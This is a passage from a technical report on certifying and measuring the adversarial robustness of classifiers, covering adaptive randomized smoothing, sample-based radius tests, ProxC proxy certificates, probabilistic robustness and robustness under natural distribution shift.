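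They set σ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, because they expected isolated images to tend to lie far from the boundary. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this certified more images than a constant σ of 0.12 or 0.25, mainly because it raised the sampling ceiling for some images. It generally did worse than a constant σ of 0.50. None of the differences in ordinary accuracy was statistically significant over eight runs. Numerical problems kept them from applying the method to ImageNet. They conclude that varying σ has limited potential and that the larger gains in earlier papers are not trustworthy.

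*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids the limit on how quickly σ can change between inputs. It proves that the standard certificate stays valid if σ is constant within the certified ball, even if it differs elsewhere. Using this result requires a proof that the rule for choosing σ gives the same value throughout the ball.

### A sound version for text

Text offers a property that can safely control the noise, because an attacker can change its length only slowly. Huang and colleagues smooth a text classifier by deleting words or word parts (tokens) at random and taking a vote over the shortened texts. Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens and still be recognisable. In AdaptDel, a text of n tokens has the deletion rate

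$$\psi(n)=\max\left(p_{\min},\ 1-\frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where p_min is the lowest permitted rate and k is roughly the number of tokens that remain. Suppose p_min is 0.9 and k is 20. A text of 200 tokens then has a deletion rate of 90%, and one of 1,000 tokens has a rate of 98%.

The certificate covers a number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or substitutes one token. To find how many edits a prediction can withstand, the method proceeds as follows:

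1. Estimate a lower limit on the leading label's share of the votes and an upper limit on the runner-up's.
2. For r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, list every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r.
3. For each combination, calculate the new length and the deletion rate that goes with it.
4. Calculate how far the leading label's share could fall and the runner-up's could rise at that new rate, for the worst possible base classifier.
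5. Stop when the runner-up could catch up.

This calculation, unlike the memory, accounts for the noise the system would use on the altered text. r edits can change the text's length by at most r, so there are few rates to check. The guarantee holds with high probability, as in other forms of randomized smoothing, and doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel on Yelp reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news. They also tested AdaptDel+, which groups texts by length and tunes the rate for each group on training data. The two methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average compared with smoothing at a fixed rate, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points. The gains were largest for long texts, and results were mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

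The paper reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts within the certified radius. In a text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, a single substitution can produce 25 million different texts, so each further edit adds about seven orders of magnitude. An improvement of 30 orders of magnitude would then correspond to only four or five additional edits.

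## Can one radius hold for most inputs with a known error rate?

One radius can hold for most inputs with a known error rate, provided that the radius comes from measurements on new inputs and not from the training settings. Unlike the fixed-radius assumption, this weaker claim allows a share η of failures and can use any radius r:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[R(x)<r\big]\le \eta.$$

A few hundred inputs can be enough to support the claim that one radius holds for most inputs with a known error rate. But the claim doesn't identify which inputs fail, and that matters a great deal if an attacker can choose the inputs.

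### Testing a radius on 459 inputs

The simplest test draws n inputs independently from Q and checks that each has a radius of at least r. If more than 1% of all inputs fall short, each draw passes with a probability below 0.99, and all n pass with a probability below 0.99ⁿ. For n = 459, this is 0.0099. A classifier with a failure rate above 1% would therefore pass less than once in a hundred tries, so a pass shows with 99% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. For a failure rate η and confidence 1 − δ, the test needs

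$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\eta)}$$

inputs. A failure rate of 0.1% takes 4,603 inputs at the same confidence. The size of the network and the number of pixels don't matter.

The usual training radius, 8/255, would fail this test. For the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, at least 20% of the test images have a smaller radius, so the chance that ten random images all reach 8/255 is at most about 11%. A 1% failure rate would require a much smaller r.

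We can also set r to the smallest of the 459 sampled radii. The guarantee is the same, because this r is too large only if none of the 459 inputs came from the most fragile 1%. However, this r can be small. If the radii are log-normal with a median of 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the smallest of 459 is typically about 0.011, less than a quarter of the median. Allowing some failures in the sample gives a larger r but requires more inputs, for example 662 if one may fail.

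The test inputs must not have been used to train the network or to choose it. If a team tests ten networks that are all slightly worse than the 1% limit and reports any that pass, the chance of at least one false pass is almost 10%, compared with 1% for a single network.

### Attack distances and proofs in the sample

If the radii come from an attack, the test limits only how often that attack succeeds. Let D(x) be the attack distance. Then

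$$\Pr[R<r]=\Pr[D<r]+\Pr[R<r\le D].$$

The last term is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within r that the attack misses. Testing more inputs tightens the limit on Pr[D < r] but does not measure the misses. If the attack misses an adversarial example on 2% of the inputs, as AutoAttack apparently did on MeanSparse, the upper limit on the failure rate from 459 passes is 3% instead of 1%.

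Certified radii avoid this problem. Bosman and colleagues needed 74 minutes per image for small MNIST networks. At that rate, a complete verifier would take about 24 days for 459 images, but this only has to be done once, and new inputs then need no search. Randomized smoothing is an alternative for larger networks. If each of its certificates has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.1%.

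Estimating a failure rate takes more inputs than showing that it is low. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) estimate the rate to within a chosen error. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 inputs. They draw these from a probabilistic program, a model that generates new examples of each class, so the estimate applies to real inputs only if the generated examples closely resemble them.

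### A radius for each level of confidence

The 459-input test gives every input the same radius. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) lets the radius depend on the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted label. The paper's symbol for the allowed failure probability is ε, but this report uses η to avoid confusion with the training radius.

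Their method plots each input on a plane, with its radius ρ on one axis and its confidence κ on the other. If the claim is that every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9 has a radius of at least 0.02, its counterexamples all lie in the corner where κ ≥ 0.9 and ρ < 0.02. Other pairs of thresholds define different corners.

A sample is an η-net (usually called an ε-net) if it has at least one point in every corner whose probability is η or more. Any corner that contains no sample points then has probability below η. This holds for all corners at once, so we can choose the thresholds after looking at the sample.

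The number of random inputs needed for a net depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the corners can separate in every possible way. Take two points, one of which has both the larger radius and the higher confidence. There is a corner that contains both, a corner for each one alone, and a corner that contains neither. No three points allow every combination, so d = 2, whatever the network or the number of pixels. A sample of size s is a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

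$$s\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\eta\ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+d\ln(2s)-\ln\big(1-e^{-s\eta/8}\big)\Big).$$

For η = δ = 0.01, the smallest such s is 6,824, about 15 times as many inputs as in the simple test. The extra inputs make it possible to set a separate radius for every level of confidence without fixing the levels in advance.

Much of this increase comes from using such a general theorem. If we fix ten confidence levels in advance and take, for each, the smallest radius among the inputs that reach it, the argument behind the 459-input test works for each level with δ/10 in place of δ, and 688 inputs are enough. A thousand levels, which should be fine enough for any practical purpose, would need 1,146 inputs.

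The limit η applies to the share of all inputs that are both confident and fragile. The failure rate among confident inputs alone can be higher. Blohm and colleagues bound it by η/p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach the confidence level. If η is 1% and only a tenth of the inputs are that confident, up to 10% of the confident inputs could have a smaller radius than claimed. The full theorem accounts for uncertainty about the share of confident inputs by replacing δ with δ/2 in the formula, which raises the result from 6,824 to 7,042.

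The result works as a lookup table. For a new input, the system runs the network once, reads its confidence and returns the smallest radius among sample inputs with at least that confidence. This is a compromise between using one radius for all inputs and searching for a radius at each input. The chance that a new input's radius is below its table entry is less than η times the number of different radii in the table, so a table with more radii needs a smaller η for the same bound.

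### How well the lookup table held up

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to about 10 million parameters. They trained half of the networks ordinarily and half with TRADES. They measured the radii with either PGD or auto_LiRPA, an incomplete verifier. The table shows the settings.

| Radii from | Networks | η | p_min | Limit on failures among confident inputs | Sample size |
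|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 989,534 |
| auto_LiRPA | MNIST | 0.25% | 5% | 5% | 31,635 |

The team then checked each lookup table on the 10,000 test images. In 211 of 230 runs, the results were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. The highest failure rate among confident inputs was 1.7%, above the limit of 1%. With δ = 0.01, two or three inconsistent runs would be expected, but there were 19. Blohm and colleagues trace many of the 19 to particular splits of the data. Without those splits, 5 of 180 runs were inconsistent.

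The likely cause is the sampling. CIFAR-10 has far fewer than 989,534 independent images, so the team added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 images held out from training for each CIFAR-10 network, making about 99 noisy copies of each image. Copies of one image give little information about other images, and the theorem covers the distribution of noisy copies, not of real photographs.

Blohm and colleagues have a version of the theorem in which an event's probability can differ by up to Λ between the sampled and the real distribution. The limit then becomes (η + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). This gives little help here, because in the PGD experiments Λ = 0.005 already raises the limit above 100%. The evidence that the tables work on real images therefore comes from the check on the test set, which for PGD covers only the distances that PGD finds.

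On a single desktop computer, a run on the largest network took about five hours with TRADES training and 39 minutes with ordinary training.

### Calibrating a cheap test against false approvals

The sampling methods discussed so far apply to clean inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a one-run substitute for a certificate, called ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), that also covers inputs an attacker has already altered. It limits how often a low-compute test accepts a prediction that the attacker has changed.

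The cheap test adds random noise to the input once, runs the network once and approves the prediction if its label gets a probability above a threshold λ. To set λ for a radius r, the method uses a few hundred unlabeled calibration inputs:

1. Run the full randomized smoothing certificate on each input and record whether it proves a radius of at least r.
2. Add noise to each input once and record the probability that the network gives to the label.
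3. For each possible λ, count the inputs that the cheap test would approve although the certificate failed. Call this number k(λ).
4. Choose the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{1+k(\lambda)}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha_r,\qquad \alpha_r=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where n is the number of calibration inputs, α is the allowed rate of false approvals and σ is the noise level.

This is a form of conformal risk control, which limits the average of an error that never increases as a threshold rises. It assumes nothing about the network and requires only that the calibration inputs and the clean version of the new input be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The added 1 counts the new input as a mistake in advance.

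With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, α_r is 2.7%. With 500 calibration inputs, at most 12 may pass the fast test without being certified.

The stricter limit α_r extends the guarantee to perturbed inputs. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input x to x′, at most r away. If the certificate holds at x, the label can't change, so a false approval is possible only if the certificate fails at x. For such an input, let q be the probability, over the random noise, that the fast test approves x. By the same argument as in randomized smoothing, the test approves x′ with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). This bound is concave in q, so if the average false-approval probability is at most α_r on clean inputs, it is at most α on perturbed ones. The system doesn't need to see x or run the certificate on it.

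The noise must be new for every query, because an attacker can break this kind of guarantee if the noise is fixed. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) notes this weakness and introduced the single-sample argument for sets of labels.

### What the cheap test costs on ImageNet

The next table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. The certified ratio is the share of images that each method accepts as stable, whether or not the label is correct. The paper uses this term for ProxC too, although ProxC's ratio is not a share of proved predictions. The error is the share of all images that pass the quick test but fail the full certificate. With the fallback, the system runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image.

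| Method | Certified ratio | Error | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | – | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

Of the 51 passes, 50 choose the label by majority vote and one runs the fast test. ProxC alone correctly accepts 53.8% of the images by the certificate's standard, or about three quarters of those that the certificate can prove. The fallback's 2.29-point lead over the full certificate is exactly the error, so its advantage is that it takes less than half the computation.

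Trusting a radius of 0.14 for every image means accepting the 29.94% for which the certificate fails. Some of those images may be stable, so 29.94% is an upper limit on the error rate. ProxC reduces that limit to 2.29% by rejecting 44% of the images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected images.

ProxC accepts and correctly labels 48.53% of the images. Hu and colleagues' best Lipschitz network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at almost the same radius. Subtracting all of ProxC's errors still leaves 46.2%. But the Lipschitz network's guarantee holds for each image separately, so the higher figure doesn't make ProxC the better choice for security.

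The method works best at small radii. At r = 0.5, ProxC alone accepts 29% of the images, compared with 54.65% for the full certificate, and at 0.75 it accepts none. The limit α_r falls from 2.7% at r = 0.14 to 0.4% at 0.5 and less than 0.1% at 0.75. Because of the added 1, a radius of 0.75 would require at least about 1,200 calibration inputs, but the team used 200 to 500.

A calibration method that uses more computation estimates each calibration image's approval probability from up to 20,000 noisy copies, instead of adding noise once, and limits the worst case directly. On a vision transformer, this raised the share of accepted images at r = 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8% and made r = 0.75 possible, with 38.9% accepted. The test still takes one pass when the system is in use.

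Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. The error stayed far below 5%, at 0.69% for r = 0.12. They apparently didn't also try to raise the approval probability, so an attacker who did might cause more errors, though on average no more than the proved 5%.

### Average guarantees and attackers who choose inputs

A guarantee on the average error rate still allows large differences between inputs. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, the certificate fails for 3.8% of the ship images ProxC approves, but for 12.0% of the cats and 12.4% of the deer. Errors also cluster just above the threshold. The error rate is 10% to 11% for images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1% for the tenth of images with the highest scores. A separate threshold for each class would reduce the imbalance between classes, but each class would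 then need its own calibration inputs.

The error rate is also averaged over calibration sets, so it may be higher for a particular set. With 200 calibration inputs at r = 0.12, the error on clean CIFAR-10 images had a mean of 2.43% and a standard deviation of 1.05 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.34 points with 5,000 inputs.

An attacker who chooses the inputs can exploit any of these averages. ProxC allows for an attacker who changes each input by up to r, but assumes that the clean inputs still arrive in their usual proportions. Someone who finds one clean image that the fast test tends to approve wrongly could submit only that image. The error rate on their submissions could then be close to 100%, although it stays below 5% for everyone else. An attacker can exploit the 459-input test and the lookup table in the same way, by looking for the 1% of inputs with small radii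 and submitting only those.

Repeated attempts also increase the risk of a wrong approval, because the noise changes each time. If an altered image with the wrong label has a 5% chance of approval per attempt, the chance of at least one approval is 64% after 20 attempts and 99% after 90. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk.

A per-input guarantee doesn't depend on who chose the input. A deterministic certificate holds for an image chosen by an attacker as well as for a random one. Randomized smoothing has a small chance of issuing a wrong certificate at each query, but that chance is no larger than stated for any input an attacker could choose.

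Average guarantees are therefore most useful when no one controls which inputs arrive, such as when checking a large dataset or deciding which images to certify with a method that needs more computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest such uses. Even then, the guarantee holds only while the distribution of clean inputs stays the same.

### Robustness to random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness measures how often the label stays correct under random perturbations of an input. It differs from the sampling tests, which consider the worst perturbation of each randomly drawn input.

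*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents PRBench, a benchmark that compares 13 training methods on this measure, using 222 models and seven datasets. The table gives some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations are uniform noise of up to 0.03 per coordinate, and the noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

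| Training | Accuracy | Noisy copies with the correct label | Images with at least 99% correct copies | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 94.90% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network withstands almost all random noise but fails against any determined attacker. The adversarially trained network misclassifies only 0.37% of the noisy copies, but AutoAttack makes it misclassify 45% of the inputs it originally got right.

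A linear classifier shows why the two measures differ so much. Suppose all 3,072 weights have the same magnitude w. The worst perturbation of size ε shifts every coordinate in the harmful direction and changes the score by 3,072wε. With noise drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε] in each coordinate, most of the shifts cancel, and the change in score has a standard deviation of only 32wε. The worst-case change is therefore 96 standard deviations. An input with an ℓ∞ radius of only ε/20 is 4.8 standard deviations from the boundary, so fewer than one random perturbation in a million changes its label. This makes sampling random points in a ball a very poor way to measure a robustness radius.

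Li and colleagues connect the two measures with a cumulative robustness curve, which shows the share of inputs for which at most a fraction t of the points in the ball violate the robustness condition. As t falls towards zero, the curve approaches the share of inputs that are stable throughout the ball. Violations can be so rare that plain sampling never finds one, so they use a rare-event simulation method that moves step by step towards points where the correct label has a smaller lead.

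Probabilistic robustness may be the more relevant measure for faulty sensors or transmission noise, and adversarial training improves it too. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved it more than methods designed for random noise, though with lower ordinary accuracy. They cautiously suggest that the specialised methods may be largely unnecessary in practice.

However, the result depends on the assumed noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) warns that a noise distribution chosen in advance may understate the true risk, and proposes a more conservative measure for cases where the distribution is unknown. In PRBench, for example, at a perturbation size of 0.1, the ordinary network keeps the correct label for 61.65% of copies with uniform noise but only 44.2% with Gaussian noise. The adversarially trained network keeps it for 96.59% and 94.5%, respectively.

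## Does the radius survive natural distribution shift?

The radius often doesn't survive natural distribution shift. Under attacks of 8/255, one of the best CIFAR-10 models correctly classifies 70.7% of the standard test images, but only 44.4% of images that come from other collections or have blur, fog or similar defects.

Natural distribution shift raises three questions that are easy to confuse because "robustness" can refer to any of them. Do shifted inputs still have a radius of at least ε? Does training for that radius make a model more accurate on shifted inputs without an attack? Does a certificate cover the shift itself, such as the change from a clear photograph to a foggy one?

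### Attacks on shifted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models on 23 shifts: four alternative image collections for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 types of computer-generated corruption, each at five strengths. The team attacked the shifted images with perturbations of the same sizes that RobustBench uses. Each model needs 80 evaluations, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

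On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞, 20 points for those in ℓ2 and 27 points for the ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops. CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ lost 38 points on CIFAR10-R, a set of renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 32 on images with altered contrast and 30 on images with simulated fog.

Robust accuracy also falls when a model makes more mistakes on unperturbed inputs, so these losses don't show how many radii have shrunk below ε. The next table separates the two effects for four CIFAR-10 models, named by training method. The accuracies are from Li and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. "Shifted" is the average over the alternative collections and the corruptions, weighting the two groups equally.

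| Model | Test images | Accuracy | Under attack | Right but unstable | Unstable share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | Standard | 93.2% | 70.7% | 22.5% | 24% |
| | Shifted | 76.0% | 44.4% | 31.6% | 42% |
| HAT | Standard | 88.1% | 60.9% | 27.2% | 31% |
| | Shifted | 69.4% | 35.1% | 34.3% | 49% |
| TRADES | Standard | 84.9% | 52.6% | 32.3% | 38% |
| | Shifted | 66.5% | 31.6% | 34.9% | 52% |
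| FBF | Standard | 83.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 48% |
| | Shifted | 64.9% | 25.3% | 39.6% | 61% |

BDM loses 26.3 points of robust accuracy on the shifted images. Of these, 17.2 come from images it misclassifies without any attack and 9.1 from correct answers that an attack can change. For FBF, the weakest of the four models, misclassifications without an attack account for the whole loss. But the share of correct answers that an attack can change rises in all four models. For BDM, a radius of 8/255 is wrong for about 24% of correct answers on standard images and 42% on shifted ones.

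The average also hides large differences between models on a single shift. Gaussian noise lowers robust accuracy by 9 points for the typical CIFAR-10 model but by 46 points for HAT.

### Why a strong trend doesn't preserve the radius

For most shifts, a model's robust accuracy on standard images predicts its robust accuracy on shifted ones, with R² above 0.9 in linear fits by Li and colleagues. This doesn't show that robustness carries over, because robust accuracy could still fall by a predictable amount.

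But R² measures only how closely the models follow the line, and the line can be far below the original values. If every model kept exactly 60% of its robust accuracy, R² would be 1, but a model that started at 70% would drop to 42%. The slope and height of the line determine how much robustness is left. For ImageNet models in fog, the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on standard images corresponds to a gain of about one point in fog.

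The team also extended the fitted lines to a hypothetical model that is right and stable on every standard test image. Its predicted robust accuracy under shift is 66% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 71% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and 43% on ImageNet. So even if the fixed-radius assumption held on every standard ImageNet image, the model would be wrong or unstable on 57% of the shifted ones. This is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞ has only 71% robust accuracy on standard images, and it applies only to models trained with existing methods. The fit is also weaker for several of the most damaging shifts, including CIFAR10-R, fog and contrast.

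The trend is still useful for choosing between models, because the model that is more robust on standard images is usually more robust under shift too. Using it may not require labels for the shifted images, because the rate at which two models agree on attacked images follows a similar line, with an R² of 0.99 for one alternative CIFAR-10 collection and 0.95 for impulse noise. But the trend only predicts what share of inputs are robust and can't identify which inputs have small radii.

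Training on extra data improved robust accuracy under shift. Among the architectures tested, vision transformers did best relative to the trend. Methods designed only for accuracy on corrupted images didn't help. One of them, CARD-Deck, labeled 83.5% of the shifted images correctly, more than BDM, but only 0.5% under attack.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) report more optimistic results in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained models on several domains at once, such as different styles of image, and found that both empirical and certified robustness carried over to a domain left out of training. Visual similarity between the domains was a poor predictor of how much robustness carried over. Most adversarially trained models, including those in OODRobustBench, learn from a single source, so part of the robustness they lose under distribution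 shift may be due to narrow training data.

### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

OODRobustBench also includes six types of attack not used in training, all on standard test images. Two use a larger ε or a different norm, two limit the change by a perceptual distance, one changes colours and one bends the image slightly. Average robust accuracy was lower under these attacks than under the type used in training, by 18 points for ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 models, 42 points for ℓ2 CIFAR-10 models and 22 points for ImageNet models.

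Robustness in one ℓp norm predicts robustness in another fairly well, with R² above 0.7. But for CIFAR-10 models trained in ℓ∞, R² is close to zero for the bending attack and for one of the perceptual attacks. For these models, a large ℓ∞ radius therefore gives almost no information about how far someone can bend the picture before the label changes.

Giving each image its own radius may help here. Ding and colleagues' max-margin training, which sets each image's radius to its distance from the decision boundary, scored 10.7 points higher on the unfamiliar attacks than expected from its ordinary robust accuracy.

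### Accuracy on natural images without an attack

Training for a radius might still be worthwhile if it made models more accurate on new kinds of photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested this with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). For the natural shifts, they used only unmodified images, such as new photographs, video frames and objects in unusual scenes.

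A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so they compare each model with what its standard accuracy would predict. Let acc₁ be the accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ the accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a curve β to models without any special robustness training, so that β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy one would expect. The effective robustness of a model f is

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

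They also define relative robustness, τ, as the change in acc₂ when someone adds a robustness method to a model.

A method can have positive effective robustness and still reduce accuracy on the shifted test. Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on the standard test and 60% on the shifted one, and an adversarially trained version scores 60% and 48%. If ordinary networks with 60% standard accuracy typically score 41% on the shifted test, the adversarially trained network's effective robustness is +7 points. But its relative robustness is −12 points, so a user who cares about accuracy should keep the ordinary network.

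Adversarially trained models showed this pattern on video. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, a model gets credit only if it correctly labels every frame in a short stretch of similar frames.

| Shifted test | Adversarially trained models | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Average | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | Average | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
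| ImageNet-R (renditions) | One PGD-trained network | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

The averages for relative robustness cover only ResNet-50 models. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes to the whole image. Adversarial training prepares a model for similar changes, so it makes sense that it helps there. But adversarially trained models lose so much standard accuracy that ordinary models still do better. The exception is the network in the last row, which beat its ordinary counterpart outright.

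On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, robustness to PGD attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness, with a correlation of −0.05. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several of the natural shifts, and it helped only a little. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

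*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi et al., 2022) extended this type of comparison to more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks and 172 pairs of datasets. Standard and shifted accuracy followed a clear line for only some pairs. For other pairs, networks with nearly the same standard accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, or all networks failed on the shifted data. Standard accuracy was still the best single predictor of accuracy under shift, and adding error under attack improved the prediction only a little. The networks differed in architecture, data augmentation and fine-tuning, but apparently not in adversarial training, so the study can't show how adversarial training affects accuracy under shift.

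### Adversarial fine-tuning of vision-language models

More recent work has tested vision-language models, which learn from both images and text. CLIP, a widely used example, was trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. It classifies an image by choosing the label whose text fits best, so it can handle datasets it was never trained on. Adversarial fine-tuning makes its image encoder, here a vision transformer, more robust to adversarial perturbations.

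In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, PMG-AFT, which fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images with a training radius of 1/255. They then tested it on four other datasets that use ImageNet's labels. The attack is ten-step PGD at 1/255, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Test images | CLIP, accuracy | PMG-AFT, accuracy | PMG-AFT, under attack | Unstable share of right answers |
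|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 39.42% | 36% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 65.10% | 59.94% | 40.95% | 32% |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 39.47% | 36.91% | 25.07% | 32% |
| ObjectNet (varied scenes) | 33.28% | 21.47% | 9.61% | 55% |
| ImageNet-A (selected hard photographs) | 29.71% | 12.32% | 3.01% | 76% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by two points but lowered average accuracy on the four shifted sets from 41.89% to 32.66%. Anyone who tested the model only on ImageNet would think that the added robustness had not reduced accuracy.

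The last column shows that shift doesn't always make correct answers less stable. The share of unstable answers is slightly lower on renditions and sketches than on ImageNet itself, but twice as high on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. So no single correction would turn a radius measured on ImageNet into one for shifted images.

The perturbations may not cause all of the accuracy loss, since Xing and colleagues note that fine-tuning CLIP on clean images also makes it generalise less well. They suspected the training data, so they fine-tuned CLIP on a million captioned web images instead. This model scored 33.29% on the four shifted sets, barely better than PMG-AFT, and only 52.43% on ImageNet, so switching to a different dataset of this size was not enough to solve the problem.

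Other papers also report lower accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), CLIP's average accuracy on 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning fell from 62.54% to 53.58% with TeCoA, the standard method, and to 58.29% with FARE, which uses no labels. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a loss of clean accuracy across architectures.

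A larger training radius can increase the loss of accuracy. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that CLIP labels 59.72% of ImageNet images correctly. After TeCoA fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, this falls to 34.89% with a training radius of 1/255 and to 27.76% with 4/255. Under a PGD attack at its training radius, the second model labels only 3.07% of the images correctly. The fixed-radius assumption therefore fails for at least 89% of the ImageNet images that this model labels correctly without an attack.

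The harm isn't universal. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for audio recordings.

### How a larger radius can mean worse features

Adversarial training can make a model rely on features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose two numbers describe each picture, one for the animal's outline and one for the background. The outline number is always 0.02 for a bird and −0.02 for a deer. The background number is either 0.5 or −0.5, and in 95% of the training pictures it is positive for a bird and negative for a deer.

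Without an attacker, a classifier can use the outline and get every picture right. But an attacker with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 can move the outline value to 0 for either animal, which makes the outline useless. The attacker can't move the background value across zero, so the best classifier under attack uses the background. It is right on 95% of the training pictures and has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 at every one of them.

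Now suppose that in the new pictures, birds and deer each appear equally often in front of the two backgrounds. The classifier gets half of the pictures wrong, which is no better than guessing, but every radius is still 0.5, so the fixed-radius assumption holds.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed this effect in linear regression. Adversarial training with ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations increased the model's reliance on such misleading features. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations did so only if the misleading features had a larger scale than the genuine ones, as in the example.

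Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that small ℓ∞ perturbations can instead improve accuracy under shift if the misleading feature matches the label only moderately often. If the genuine feature separates the classes more easily, the benefit can remain even when the match is very strong. They tested linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, because it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real images. These conditions may explain why the evidence from real datasets is mixed, but nobody can yet check them on real photographs.

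### A small change to the eye, a large one in pixels

The certificates in earlier sections cover every change up to a given length, and natural changes are usually much longer. Brightening every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), moves an image by 0.1 in ℓ∞. That is more than three times 8/255, yet the picture is still easy to recognise. The same change moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 in ℓ2, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5.

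Cullen and colleagues describe randomized smoothing's guarantees as covering additive perturbations, but the method can't realistically certify a radius that large. With 10,000 noisy copies of an input, the certified radius is at most 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. This means σ would have to be at least 1.7, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

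A certificate at 8/255 therefore neither proves that the label survives the brightening nor suggests that it changes. A certificate for brightness alone can cover a larger change, because it needs to hold in only one direction. For example, a linear classifier with the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/7 ≈ 0.07 at an input where the score is 0.5, which is less than the change of 0.1. But brightening both coordinates by t changes the score by 3t − 4t = −t, so the label stays the same up to t = 0.5.

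### Certificates for a shift in the whole distribution

Another approach is to certify a model's accuracy on a new distribution instead of its prediction on each image. This requires a measure of how far the distribution has shifted, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that images have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) guarantees a minimum accuracy for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance. It works for any network, because it transforms the inputs at random when the model runs. Gaussian noise shows how such a guarantee can arise. If an image moves by an ℓ2 distance d, the probability that the network labels one noisy copy correctly changes by at most

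$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

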